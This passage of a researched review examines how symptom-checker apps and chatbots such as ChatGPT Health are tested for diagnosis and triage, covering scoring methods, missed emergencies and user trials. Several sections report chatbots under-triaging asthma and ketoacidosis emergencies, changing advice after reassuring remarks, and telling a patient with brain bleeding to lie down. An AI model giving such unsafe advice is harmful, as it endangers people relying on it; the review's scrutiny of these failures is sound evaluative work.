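When the cases were weighted by how common each disease is, Babylon listed the true disease 97.9% of the time and the doctors 85.3%. This weighting lets a few very common diseases dominate the score. One doctor's score fell from 81% to 52%, mainly because of a single missed case.

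Babylon had also advertised a score of 81% on the diagnostic part of the GP licensing exam, as Telecare Aware reported. Razzaki and colleagues reported scores of 86.7% on 15 practice questions and 75.0% on 36 practice consultations, which average 81%. In both sets, a case counted as correct if the disease was among the first three suggestions. They acknowledged that the full exam tests many other skills and that their results don't show the system could pass it.

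### Cases that an app refuses

Razzaki and colleagues also tested Babylon on 30 of Semigran and colleagues' 45 vignettes, leaving out those about children, skin conditions and tetanus, which the system didn't cover. Babylon put the correct disease first in 21 of the 30 cases (70%), compared with an average of 75.3% for three doctors. Omitting such cases was normal practice, but counting the 15 omitted cases as wrong would lower Babylon's score to 47%.

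Schmieding and colleagues tested 22 apps on 45 cases, which could have produced 990 triage results. The apps produced 796, and the accuracy figures omit the rest. If refusals counted as errors, an accuracy of 56% would fall to roughly 45%. The 56% figure is relevant to someone whose problem the app accepts, and the 45% figure to someone deciding which app to install.

Hammoud and colleagues tested six apps on 400 vignettes and reported why some cases produced no list of diseases. K Health, for example, rejected 35 cases because the patient was under 18. The right-hand column below is calculated from their figures.

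| App | Cases with a list | Correct disease first, of all 400 | Correct disease first, of cases with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avey | 398 | 67.5% | 68% |
| Ada | 400 | 54% | 54% |
| K Health | 345 | 28% | 32% |
| Buoy | 316 | 26% | 33% |
| WebMD | 394 | 25% | 25% |
| Babylon | 34 | 2% | 26% |

Babylon moves from far behind every other app to roughly level with WebMD. Its 26% is based on only 34 cases, which may have been unusually easy. It isn't clear why the app gave no list for 351 cases that it otherwise completed.

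### When the developer runs the test

Hammoud and colleagues work for the company that makes Avey, the top-scoring app. Avey also scored higher than the three doctors' average of 61.2%, although one of the doctors scored 72.5%.

The researchers took several steps to reduce bias. At least five of seven outside doctors had to approve each case, and other doctors entered the cases into the symptom checkers. The researchers also published the cases and screenshots of the results so anyone can check them.

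But an internal team chose and wrote the cases, and these doctors came from the researchers' professional networks. A team that has spent years building an app may think of diseases and details that its app handles well. Ada produced a list for every case, so the selection of diseases can't have been very one-sided. An independent test with new cases is needed to find out how much of Avey's 13-point lead over Ada would remain.

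### The person at the keyboard

*Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* (Meczner, Cohen and colleagues) examined how much the tester affects the result. The researchers work for Healthily and used its app, but they were studying the method rather than promoting the score. Laypeople entered 114 vignettes in groups of three.

One group chose which symptoms to enter first, and their agreement beyond chance (kappa) on the app's top diagnosis was 0.49 out of a possible 1. Agreement was 0.66 in a second group, which was given the opening symptoms, and 0.72 in a third group, which also had to deny any symptom that the vignette didn't mention.

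Even in this strictest group, the app's accuracy was 43.9% with one tester, 50.9% with another and 57.0% with the third. The testers used the same app, patients and instructions, but the highest and lowest scores differ by 15 cases, or 13 percentage points. The middle half of the apps in Schmieding and colleagues' study scored between 37.5% and 51.7% for diagnosis, a range only slightly wider than that gap. A single research assistant, who was not a native English speaker, entered all the cases in that study, which Schmieding and colleagues call their greatest limitation.

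Some of the disagreement came from plain mistakes and some from gaps in the vignettes. After a tester reported a cough, the app required the tester to say whether it was dry or productive, which the vignette didn't specify. Another vignette mentioned multiple sexual partners but not protection, and all three testers told the app that the patient had had unprotected sex.

Hammoud and colleagues prefer doctors as testers because they can fill such gaps sensibly. However, a doctor who recognises the disease in the vignette may give the answer that fits it, which would make the app look more accurate than it is for ordinary users.

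### Textbook patients and real ones

Semigran and colleagues took their vignettes from teaching materials and a medical website. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*, which reuses these vignettes, shows that at least 30 of the 45 include findings from a physical examination or laboratory tests. A person at home would have few of these findings. Some vignettes describe problems that people seldom look up, such as recurrent mouth ulcers, which are easy to recognise after the first time.

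Real cases seem to be harder for symptom checkers. In one study that Riboli-Sasco and colleagues reviewed, apps were less accurate on vignettes based on transcripts of calls to a British health line than on the other vignettes.

Kopka describes two attempts to build more representative sets of test cases. For one, researchers drew cases from 8,794 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, according to how common each type of symptom was. For the other, from 2026, researchers sampled 50,000 of 3.2 million requests to a German triage service, grouped similar cases and used a language model to turn the records back into written vignettes. Both sets are closer to what people report, but forum users may differ from app users, and a language model may write more clearly than a worried patient.

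### What SCARF asks studies to report

Kopka and Feufel (2026) respond to these problems in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* with the Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF), which includes a 19-topic checklist and applies to both apps and language models. Its main requirements are as follows.

| Part of the study | What SCARF asks for |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Which decision the test is about, and which users the result should apply to |
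| Cases | A sample of real cases that reflects how common symptoms and levels of urgency are, with at least 45 vignettes |
| Reference | Two panels of doctors who rate the cases independently and then reach a consensus |
| Entry | At least two testers for every case, who follow a protocol and answer "not sure" when the vignette lacks the information |
| Triage levels | Emergency, non-emergency and self-care, with a check on whether other groupings change the result |
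| Results | Agreement between testers, accuracy overall and at each level, safety of the advice, tendency to over-triage, and the share of cases that receive any advice |

The last row would have made many of the older results easier to interpret, because readers could have seen whether an app had missed emergencies or given no result for a fifth of the cases.

The framework also pools testers' results by majority vote, which is more debatable. If the app tells two testers to seek emergency care and a third to stay at home, the case counts as "emergency". This gives a steadier estimate of the app's accuracy, but a real user who enters symptoms as the third tester did would still be told to stay at home. The reported agreement between testers therefore matters as much as the pooled score.

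SCARF also recommends trying the vignettes on some apps first and dropping any case that the apps with better overall scores don't solve more often than the weaker ones. This removes badly written cases, but it could also remove a good case that exposes a weakness shared by the best apps. In the Reddit-based set, similar statistical filtering reduced 45 vignettes to 27. With 27 cases, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

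The framework is designed for triage, so it doesn't specify how to judge whether a diagnosis matches the reference. Kopka and Feufel also leave open how to handle language models that give different answers to the same input, and whether vignettes can represent unusual forms of a disease. They treat a vignette test as a way to choose which tools to study with users and then in clinical trials.

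## Which dangerous errors does an average accuracy hide, and who bears them?

Suppose two symptom checkers each advise 1,000 users, 20 of whom have an emergency, and each gives the right triage advice to 800. System A misses two of the emergencies and system B misses 15.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies recognised, of 20 | 18 | 5 |
| Other users advised correctly, of 980 | 782 | 795 |
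| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity for emergencies | 90% | 25% |

Sensitivity is the share of emergencies that a system recognises:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{emergencies recognised}}{\text{all emergencies}}$$

Both systems are 80% accurate because B misses 13 more emergencies than A but gives 13 more correct answers to the other users. Sensitivity is also hard to measure when emergencies are rare. Even a test with 1,000 users includes only 20 emergencies, so the 95% confidence interval for A's 90% sensitivity runs from about 68% to 99%.

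Accuracy counts all errors equally. If a missed emergency counts as $w$ ordinary errors, A's errors add up to $2w+198$ and B's to $15w+185$. A is better whenever $w > 1$, that is, whenever missing an emergency is worse than an ordinary error.

*Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* also found, in 37 emergency department patients, that tools with similar triage agreement can differ in safety. Ada agreed with the doctors' triage in 62% of cases and ChatGPT 3.5 in 59%, but Ada's advice was unsafe in 14% and ChatGPT 3.5's in 41%. ChatGPT 4.0 had the highest agreement, at 76%, but its advice was still unsafe in 22% of cases. Its rate of unsafe advice differs from Ada's by only three patients, so that difference may be due to chance.

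### What over-cautious advice costs

A system could reach 100% sensitivity by sending everyone to hospital. Its accuracy would be only 2% in the example above, but 50% in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, where half of the 50 cases needed immediate emergency care. Six language models averaged 89% on those cases.

Over-triage takes up scarce appointments and can harm patients through unnecessary tests and treatments, as Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*. Some of them worked for companies that make digital triage tools. The paper cites the American College of Surgeons, which accepts 5% under-triage and 25 to 35% over-triage for injured patients.

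*Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* shows a trade-off between missing emergencies and sending people to care they don't need. With a default prompt, language models recognised both of the study's emergency cases every time but gave the right advice in only 13.4% of self-care cases. A prompt based on how people recognise familiar situations raised correct self-care advice to 29.8% but lowered emergency recognition to 98%.

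Suppose 600 of 1,000 users need only self-care and 20 have an emergency. The second prompt would then correctly reassure about 98 more people and miss 0.4 more emergencies, which is roughly 250 more people reassured for each extra emergency missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does, which accuracy figures don't measure. The 98% figure comes from repeated runs of only two cases.

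An average can also hide dangerous errors in human triage. Nguyen and colleagues cite a review of out-of-hours telephone triage, which found that triage was safe for 97% of all patients and 89% of those with urgent problems, but for only 46% in studies of high-risk groups.

### Scores that give severe diseases extra weight

Triage errors are fairly easy to weigh because the levels of urgency have an order, but errors in a list of diagnoses are harder to weigh. *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022), by the same researchers as DDXPlus and from the same year, proposes a way to train and score systems on severe diseases separately.

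Their agent, CASANDE, receives a reward during the interview for clearing severe diseases that the patient's findings don't support:

$$R_{\text{Sev}}=\gamma\,\text{SevOut}_{t+1}-\text{SevOut}_t$$

$\text{SevOut}_t$ is the number of severe diseases that are on neither the reference list nor the agent's own list after $t$ questions, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The agent receives this reward only when the number changes. Suppose ten severe diseases aren't on a patient's reference list and the agent suspects three of them, so $\text{SevOut}$ is 7. Ignoring the discount, the agent gains a point if the next answer leads it to rule out one of the three, and loses a point if the answer leads it to suspect a fourth.

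A second reward, at the end of the interview, covers the severe diseases that do belong on the list:

$$V=-\text{CE}(b,y)+w\,\frac{\text{SevIn}}{\text{Sev}_y}$$

CE (cross-entropy) measures how badly the agent's probabilities $b$ match the reference probabilities $y$. The fraction is the share of severe diseases on the reference list that the agent also lists, and $w$ is its weight.

Fansi Tchango and colleagues compare finished systems by the harmonic mean of two rates, $2IO/(I+O)$. The rule-in rate $I$ is the share of severe diseases belonging on the list that the system includes, and the rule-out rate $O$ is the share of severe diseases not belonging on it that the system leaves out. The score is close to zero if either rate is, so a system can't do well by listing every severe disease or none.

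| System | Trained to name | True disease first | Severe-disease score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and Yu's method | The true disease | 99.2% | 11.0% |
| Yuan and Yu's method | The whole differential | 75.4% | 69.4% |
| CASANDE | The true disease | 98.8% | 10.6% |
| CASANDE | The whole differential | 69.7% | 73.9% |

Yuan and Yu's method scored 11% mainly because it left out severe diseases that were on the reference list but that the patient didn't have. It nearly always named the disease the patient did have, so the score doesn't mean that it missed most severe illnesses. These omissions do no harm with synthetic patients, whose findings are almost enough to identify the disease. But a real patient's chest pain could have several causes, and dropping the dangerous ones too soon could be fatal.

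The score also has weaknesses. It counts every severe disease equally, and its reference lists come from a commercial program, so a system also earns points for copying that program's judgement. The special rewards seem to matter less than the training target, since CASANDE still scored 73.6% without any of them on a separate set of validation patients.

### Partial credit for a near miss

*H-DDx* weighs errors by how closely the wrong disease is related to the right one. It uses the ICD, which sorts diseases into chapters, sections and categories. For each patient, the method adds to every diagnosis the groups that contain it, giving a set $C$ for the reference list and a set $\hat{C}$ for the system's list. It then calculates

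$$P=\frac{|C\cap\hat{C}|}{|\hat{C}|},\qquad R=\frac{|C\cap\hat{C}|}{|C|}$$

averages each over all patients, and takes the harmonic mean.

Suppose the patient has a heart attack and the system answers "angina", chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart. The ICD puts the two in different categories but in the same section and chapter, so two of the three entries match and the score is 0.67. "Migraine" would score zero. This partial credit seems reasonable as a measure of medical knowledge, but the score is also 0.67 if the patient has angina and the system answers "heart attack". The first error could keep someone at home during a heart attack, while the second sends someone to hospital unnecessarily.

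The choice of score can change which model looks best. The small medical model MediPhi ranked 20th of 22 models on whether its five answers included the true disease, but second under the new score. In one case, a woman had bronchiectasis, a lasting widening of the airways. GPT-4o listed it and scored 0.21, while MediPhi left it out and scored 0.57. MediPhi's list was better than that omission suggests, because it included three of the other four diseases on the reference list, among them tuberculosis and lung cancer. But the formula gave no extra credit for naming dangerous diseases.

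### Missed emergencies among real chest-pain patients

A more direct approach is to count how often a system misses diseases that can kill within hours. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a new benchmark, EDBench-CP. It contains 9,302 real visits to a Boston emergency department by patients with chest pain, all of whom the hospital admitted. The published scores come from 400 of these visits. In 139 of them, the patient had a time-critical diagnosis such as a heart attack, a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) or a tear in the aorta.

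Each model starts with the triage record and the patient's history. It can then order examinations, blood tests, heart tracings and scans, each at a price, and it receives the real results. When it decides it has enough evidence, it gives a diagnosis in its own words. Another language model grades the answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 or 2 on a time-critical case counts as a dangerous miss.

Qwen3.8-27B had the highest average grade of ten models, but it diagnosed only about half of the patients correctly and missed 30% of the time-critical cases. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a slightly lower average grade but missed the fewest time-critical cases, at 24.5%. The worst model missed 45%. The first two differ by only eight patients, so their order could easily change in another sample, but the model with the highest average grade is not necessarily the safest.

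Test results that the models didn't look at explain only some of the failures. In failed heart attack cases, the models looked at about one of the three available results for troponin (a blood marker of heart damage), and a normal early result can be misleading. But in 45% of all failed cases, the same model also failed when given the complete record at once.

Doctors also found the task hard. Four emergency physicians in China worked through translated versions of the cases and missed 34% of the time-critical diagnoses, with individual rates from 26% to 50%. The comparison is rough because the physicians were using unfamiliar software and each saw different patients. The ten models also all have public weights, and stronger closed models might do better.

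These percentages don't apply to home symptom checkers, which can't order scans or blood tests. Some diagnostic errors also matter less at home. Mistaking a torn aorta for a heart attack is dangerous in a hospital, because the treatments differ, but at home the right advice for both is to call an ambulance.

### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it between 9 and 11 January in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, added obstacles to getting care, and added remarks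 such as a friend saying "it's nothing serious".

The chatbot was right 66% of the time on the half of the vignettes that had a single correct triage level. Its accuracy was 93% when the patient should see a doctor within weeks and 77% when the patient should do so within 24 to 48 hours, but only 35% when the patient could stay at home and 48% in emergencies. In the other 52% of emergency responses, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

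That 52% is 33 of 64 responses, all to cases of either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot recognised the emergency in all 128 responses. Together, the two sets give an under-triage rate of 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its users, because the researchers chose which emergencies to include. The difference between the two sets suggests that the chatbot recognises textbook emergencies but struggles when the danger lies in how the illness may develop.

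The finding about played-down symptoms also comes from borderline cases, where two triage levels were acceptable. In these cases, the added remarks, some falsely reassuring and others falsely alarming, raised the share of responses with changed advice from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 40 changes, including those without a remark, 21 were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 changes that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the acceptable range. The remarks had no significant effect in the clear cases.

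ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis helpline. For a man who had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal blood results. Blood results have no bearing on whether he needed the helpline, and a triage score doesn't measure whether the banner appears.

### Would a different format give a different answer?

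OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people actually use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). That objection has some merit, because the study's prompt made the chatbot choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. OpenAI had also said at launch that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but this disclaimer doesn't answer the criticism, because people with symptoms will ask anyway.

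*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same vignettes. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region. They used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette, and on that variant ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies.

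| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write | One of four letters | 84.4% | 21% |

Overall accuracy varies by less than six percentage points, while under-triage of emergencies varies threefold. Graders classed the advice in every free-text "miss" as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But most of the replies told the patient to be seen the same day, or to check their blood sugar and ketones and go to hospital if the results were high. A grader has to reduce that conditional advice to a single letter. It may be good advice for someone with a meter, but someone without one needs the reply's other instruction, to go to hospital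 if they can't check.

The most consistent apparent failure was the asthma case with symptoms only, for which the models mostly chose a level below "emergency" in every format. But a physician who audited some of the replies disagreed that this patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to an emergency department. The three physicians in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study had agreed closely on their triage levels, and the team argues that no experienced clinician would delay care for the version with blood results, in which rising carbon dioxide is a sign of failing breathing. Excluding all asthma cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 5 of its 32 responses to emergencies, or 16%.

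A later test did not require chatbots to answer with a letter. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 breathing-related questions through their ordinary websites (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). Respiratory doctors graded the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. A third of the questions described situations that needed immediate emergency care.

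| Chatbot | Clinically acceptable replies | Under-triage, all questions | Under-triage, emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3% | 9.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74.0% | 13.3% | 22% |

These rates are much lower than 52%, but each chatbot's rate for emergencies is well above its overall rate. ChatGPT's 8% is four of its 50 replies to emergency questions. Other models have done better on narrower sets of cases. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, three models classified every urgent case as urgent, and most of their errors on less urgent cases were on the cautious side.

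### Learning from real triage errors

Another way to look for dangerous errors is to test a symptom checker on cases that people have already got wrong. Ilicki, Edman and colleagues did this in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, using a symptom checker that most Swedish regions use. The paper's listed affiliations include Platform24 Healthcare, a company that sells digital triage software, so this is not an independent academic test.

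The researchers collected 146 reports of telephone triage errors that harmed or could have harmed a patient. After removing reports with too little information or extremely atypical symptoms, they turned 69 into vignettes. Seven physicians entered each vignette into the symptom checker. The researchers then discarded five vignettes and a number of individual trials, mostly because the physician had added or left out symptoms, leaving 390 of 483 trials. The checker gave the right level of urgency in 91% of these and at least the necessary level in 94%.

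These figures look better than they should because the test counted an answer as right if it agreed with Sweden's national triage guidelines, which are also the source of the checker's rules. The test therefore mainly shows that the software follows those guidelines, which is useful but doesn't establish that patients would have been safe. The test could also hardly reveal over-caution, because about three quarters of the cases needed immediate care and none needed only self-care.

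All 25 under-triaged trials come from four vignettes. Two of these describe children who are unusually thirsty or urinate a lot, which can be the first sign of diabetes. Under the guidelines, a doctor should see such a child within a few hours. The software's designers deliberately relaxed this to 24 hours if the child had no other warning signs, so all seven physicians received the lower urgency for both vignettes. Among cases that the guidelines put in the "within a few hours" group, the checker assigned too low an urgency in 22% of trials, all of them involving these children. Because a rule-based system gives the same answer every time, a mistake in one rule affects every patient that rule applies to.

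### Whose errors are they?

An average can also hide differences between groups of patients. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. Neither this difference nor the one between men and women was statistically significant. But the data are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from about 8 points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients. To reliably detect a true gap of 2.7 points, a study would need nearly 3,000 responses from each group, and more if the responses came from a small number of vignettes.

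In the ketoacidosis vignette that included blood results, the chatbot under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. With so few patients, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 28% of the time, and the study has many vignettes in which such a gap could appear. Ramaswamy and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues that did find effects of race and sex in general-purpose language models. ChatGPT Health may have better safeguards, or the newer test may have been too small to detect such effects.

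A system could make more errors for some groups even if it shows no bias in how it treats their names or descriptions. A fifth of the EDBench-CP patients were recorded as coming to hospital with breathlessness, palpitations or weakness, and their chest pain emerged only later. They had a time-critical illness slightly more often than the other patients (18.8% compared with 15.8%). Wu and colleagues note that such atypical presentations are most common in women, older people and people with diabetes. A test that leaves out atypical cases, as the Swedish test did with the most extreme ones, may therefore overstate how well a system serves these groups.

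The clearest measured difference is between patients who can supply test results and those who can't. ChatGPT Health chose the right level of care in 77.9% of clear-case responses with examination or test findings and 54.6% without them. The six models in the retest also did worse without these findings in every format for which Fraile Navarro and colleagues report the two results separately. Both studies used the same vignettes, so the difference has been shown across models but not yet across different sets of cases. The correct answer also stays the same when the findings are removed, even when the shorter vignette is less clear. The gap doesn't always mean more danger, because in many of its extra errors ChatGPT Health recommended a needless doctor's visit for a minor illness.

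Writing style had a smaller and less consistent effect. Rewriting the cases in a patient's words lowered the six models' accuracy by about two points on open-ended questions and raised it by nearly three on multiple-choice questions. A physician had checked that the rewritten cases kept all the medical facts, so the result doesn't cover patients who leave out or misremember important details.

*Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) compared English and French versions of 180 written cases. Two physicians scored the diagnosis and the reasoning out of 18. Four of the five models did better in English, by 0.4 to 0.9 points on average, while OpenAI's o3 showed no overall difference. Most of the gap was in the reasoning. On the final diagnosis alone, only Llama-3.1-405B was significantly worse in French,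 with full marks in 63% of assessments compared with 68% in English. All five models are old, and French has plenty of training text, so the result is weak evidence about current models or less widely written languages.

*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a model on cases in Japanese and found that, with every type of simulated user, the model repeatedly gave advice that wasn't urgent enough when a patient had serious warning signs. The failure may have little to do with Japanese, since models also underestimate the urgency of some emergencies in English. Finding out whether the language matters would require testing the same cases in both languages.

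## What happens when real people use these systems?

A vignette test leaves out the user, who has to decide what to type, make sense of the reply and act on it. Three recent studies included users. Their main results range from under 35% to 90%, partly because they measure different things.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses ranging from a cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Participants imagined being the patient and chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses in each of four groups.

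Three groups consulted a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The doctors who wrote the scenarios had agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors listed the conditions they would consider, and an answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on their combined list.

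The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no participant in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
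| Participant chooses the right level of care | 44.2% or less | 44.2% or less | 44.2% or less |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average (some later papers give 94.5%). The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose the level of care. Participants chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and they tended to underestimate the urgency. Better communication would have solved only part of this problem, because the models alone were right 56.3% of the time.

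### Where did the information get lost?

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average. Accuracy therefore fell by roughly 26 percentage points between the scenario and the chatbot's replies, and by at least 34 more between those replies and the participant's final answer.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

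Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers present this as an example of inconsistency, but only the participant who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a typical sign of this kind of bleeding. The chatbot could have asked the other participant how the headache started. Even without a sudden onset, a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis, so the advice to lie down was dangerous.

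The chatbots also made mistakes that had little to do with missing symptoms. Two chatbots focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress.

Participants also had trouble picking out the right suggestion. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have been almost as accurate. Participants earned only £2.25 each, so some may not have tried hard, but that doesn't explain why the control group did better.

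Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they had difficulty with different scenarios. Tests with simulated patients in CRAFT-MD showed that models lose accuracy in conversation, but a simulation would have missed much of the problem in the Oxford trial.

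### How much of this applies to current chatbots?

On their project website, Bean and colleagues conclude that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". That is a fair summary of the results for naming conditions, but not for choosing a level of care, where the control group did no better than those using the models. It also describes three models tested between August and October 2024, all of which are now far behind the best ones.

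A newer model would probably give better advice on the level of care, and it might ask more questions. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will do better on medical benchmarks, but they leave open whether users will benefit. The models in the trial already named a relevant condition almost every time when given the whole scenario, so more medical knowledge would not have done much to help users identify conditions. Improvement there would have to come from better questions and clearer answers.

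It is hard to say how acting out a scenario affected the results. Someone with a real headache can check whether their neck is stiff, and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully. But real patients may be frightened or in pain, and they don't have a written list of their symptoms.

The trial also suggests that users' opinions are not a reliable measure of how well these systems work. Participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, though they had done no better at choosing care and worse at naming conditions.

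### Five ways to interview a Fitbit user

In the *SymptomAI* study, Breda and colleagues tested five versions of a chatbot on people with symptoms of their own. They invited Fitbit users in the United States through the app between June 2025 and April 2026 and randomly assigned each person to one version.

| Version | How the conversation worked |
|---|---|
| User-led | The agent had to keep to health topics and list possible diagnoses, but had no instructions to ask questions |
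| Fixed questions | It asked standard questions about the symptoms, such as when they began and what made them worse, in at most six turns |
| Flexible questions | It covered the same topics in its own words and could skip irrelevant ones |
| Free questions, running list | It chose its own questions and updated its list of diagnoses at every turn |
| Free questions, final list | It chose its own questions and gave a list only at the end |

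Top-5 accuracy was 77.5% for the two versions with standard questions and 72.1% for the two that chose their own. Each of these four versions did significantly better than the user-led one. The paper reports an average gain of 27.57% but doesn't make clear whether this is relative or in percentage points. The user-led version's accuracy would be about 59% if the gain is relative and 47% if it is in percentage points. Either way, the gain is large for a change in instructions alone.

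The versions that chose their own questions did no better than those that followed a standard list, even though methods that calculate information gain are mainly meant to adapt the questions to the patient. But the comparison appears to rest on the 517 conversations that clinicians assessed, or about 100 per version, so it could easily have missed a real difference of several points in either direction.

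### Who supplied the diagnoses?

The study is often described by its 13,917 participants, but most of them contributed nothing to the accuracy figures.

| Stage | People | Share of those who completed a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 40,000 | |
| Completed at least one conversation | 13,917 | 100% |
| Reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider | 1,228 | 9% |
| Assessed by clinicians | 517 | 4% |

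People whose cough cleared up without a visit to the doctor had no diagnosis to report, so the 9% probably leaves out many mild illnesses. Breda and colleagues compared the people who reported a diagnosis with the rest and found only small differences in age, gender and type of illness. A statistical model could barely predict who would report a diagnosis. This suggests that the two groups had a similar mix of people and diseases, but it doesn't show that their illnesses were equally severe or equally easy to recognise.

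The reference diagnosis was the one each participant reported receiving from a doctor. Participants may have misremembered it, and the doctor may have been wrong. The researchers cite an estimate that 10 to 15% of clinical encounters lead to a diagnostic error. If a tenth of the reference diagnoses were wrong, even a perfect system would score only about 90%, so such errors usually make a good system look worse than it is.

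Other problems could make the system look better than it is. Some participants already had their diagnosis when they started chatting and may have described their symptoms in terms they had learned from their doctor. Breda and colleagues acknowledge that people with long experience of a chronic illness might do this. Others saw a doctor afterwards and reported the diagnosis two weeks later. They had already seen the agent's list and could have mentioned it at the appointment, which would make the doctor more likely to agree with it.

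These problems affect all five versions, so the comparison between versions is more reliable than the measured accuracy of any one version. The comparison could still be biased if the version influenced who finished the conversation or reported a diagnosis. For instance, people with vague complaints might be more likely to give up on a long interview.

The researchers also tested the system on 1,509 people from a general survey panel and found a top-5 accuracy of 72.6%, compared with 77.7% for Fitbit users. This shows that the result isn't limited to Fitbit users. It doesn't make the diagnoses more reliable, because both groups reported their own diagnoses and a program scored the results.

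Fitbit data provided some evidence that didn't depend on anyone's memory. Among 1,546 people whom the agent diagnosed with a respiratory infection, measurements such as night-time heart rate changed in the days before the conversation, so as a group they were probably ill. The measurements can't confirm that any one of them had flu rather than another infection.

### Was SymptomAI better than doctors?

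For each of the 517 conversations, two clinicians read the transcript and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. Another clinician then judged these lists and the agent's without knowing who had written them. The agent's list came first in just over half of the cases, compared with the one third expected by chance.

The agent's lists also contained the reported diagnosis more often. Breda and colleagues give an odds ratio of 2.56, from a test that counts only the cases where exactly one of the two lists contained the diagnosis. In those cases, it was the agent's list about 72% of the time (2.56 / 3.56).

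This is good evidence that a language model can read a symptom interview at least as well as a doctor can. It is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that the system's "end-to-end" performance is better than that of board-certified clinicians, because the clinicians couldn't question or examine the patients or look at their records.

The agent was significantly more accurate than the clinicians only when they were neutral or not confident about their own list. When they were confident, they did about as well as the agent. In a clinic, a doctor who wasn't confident would ask another question or order a test, so the difference was largest where the study's conditions were least like ordinary practice.

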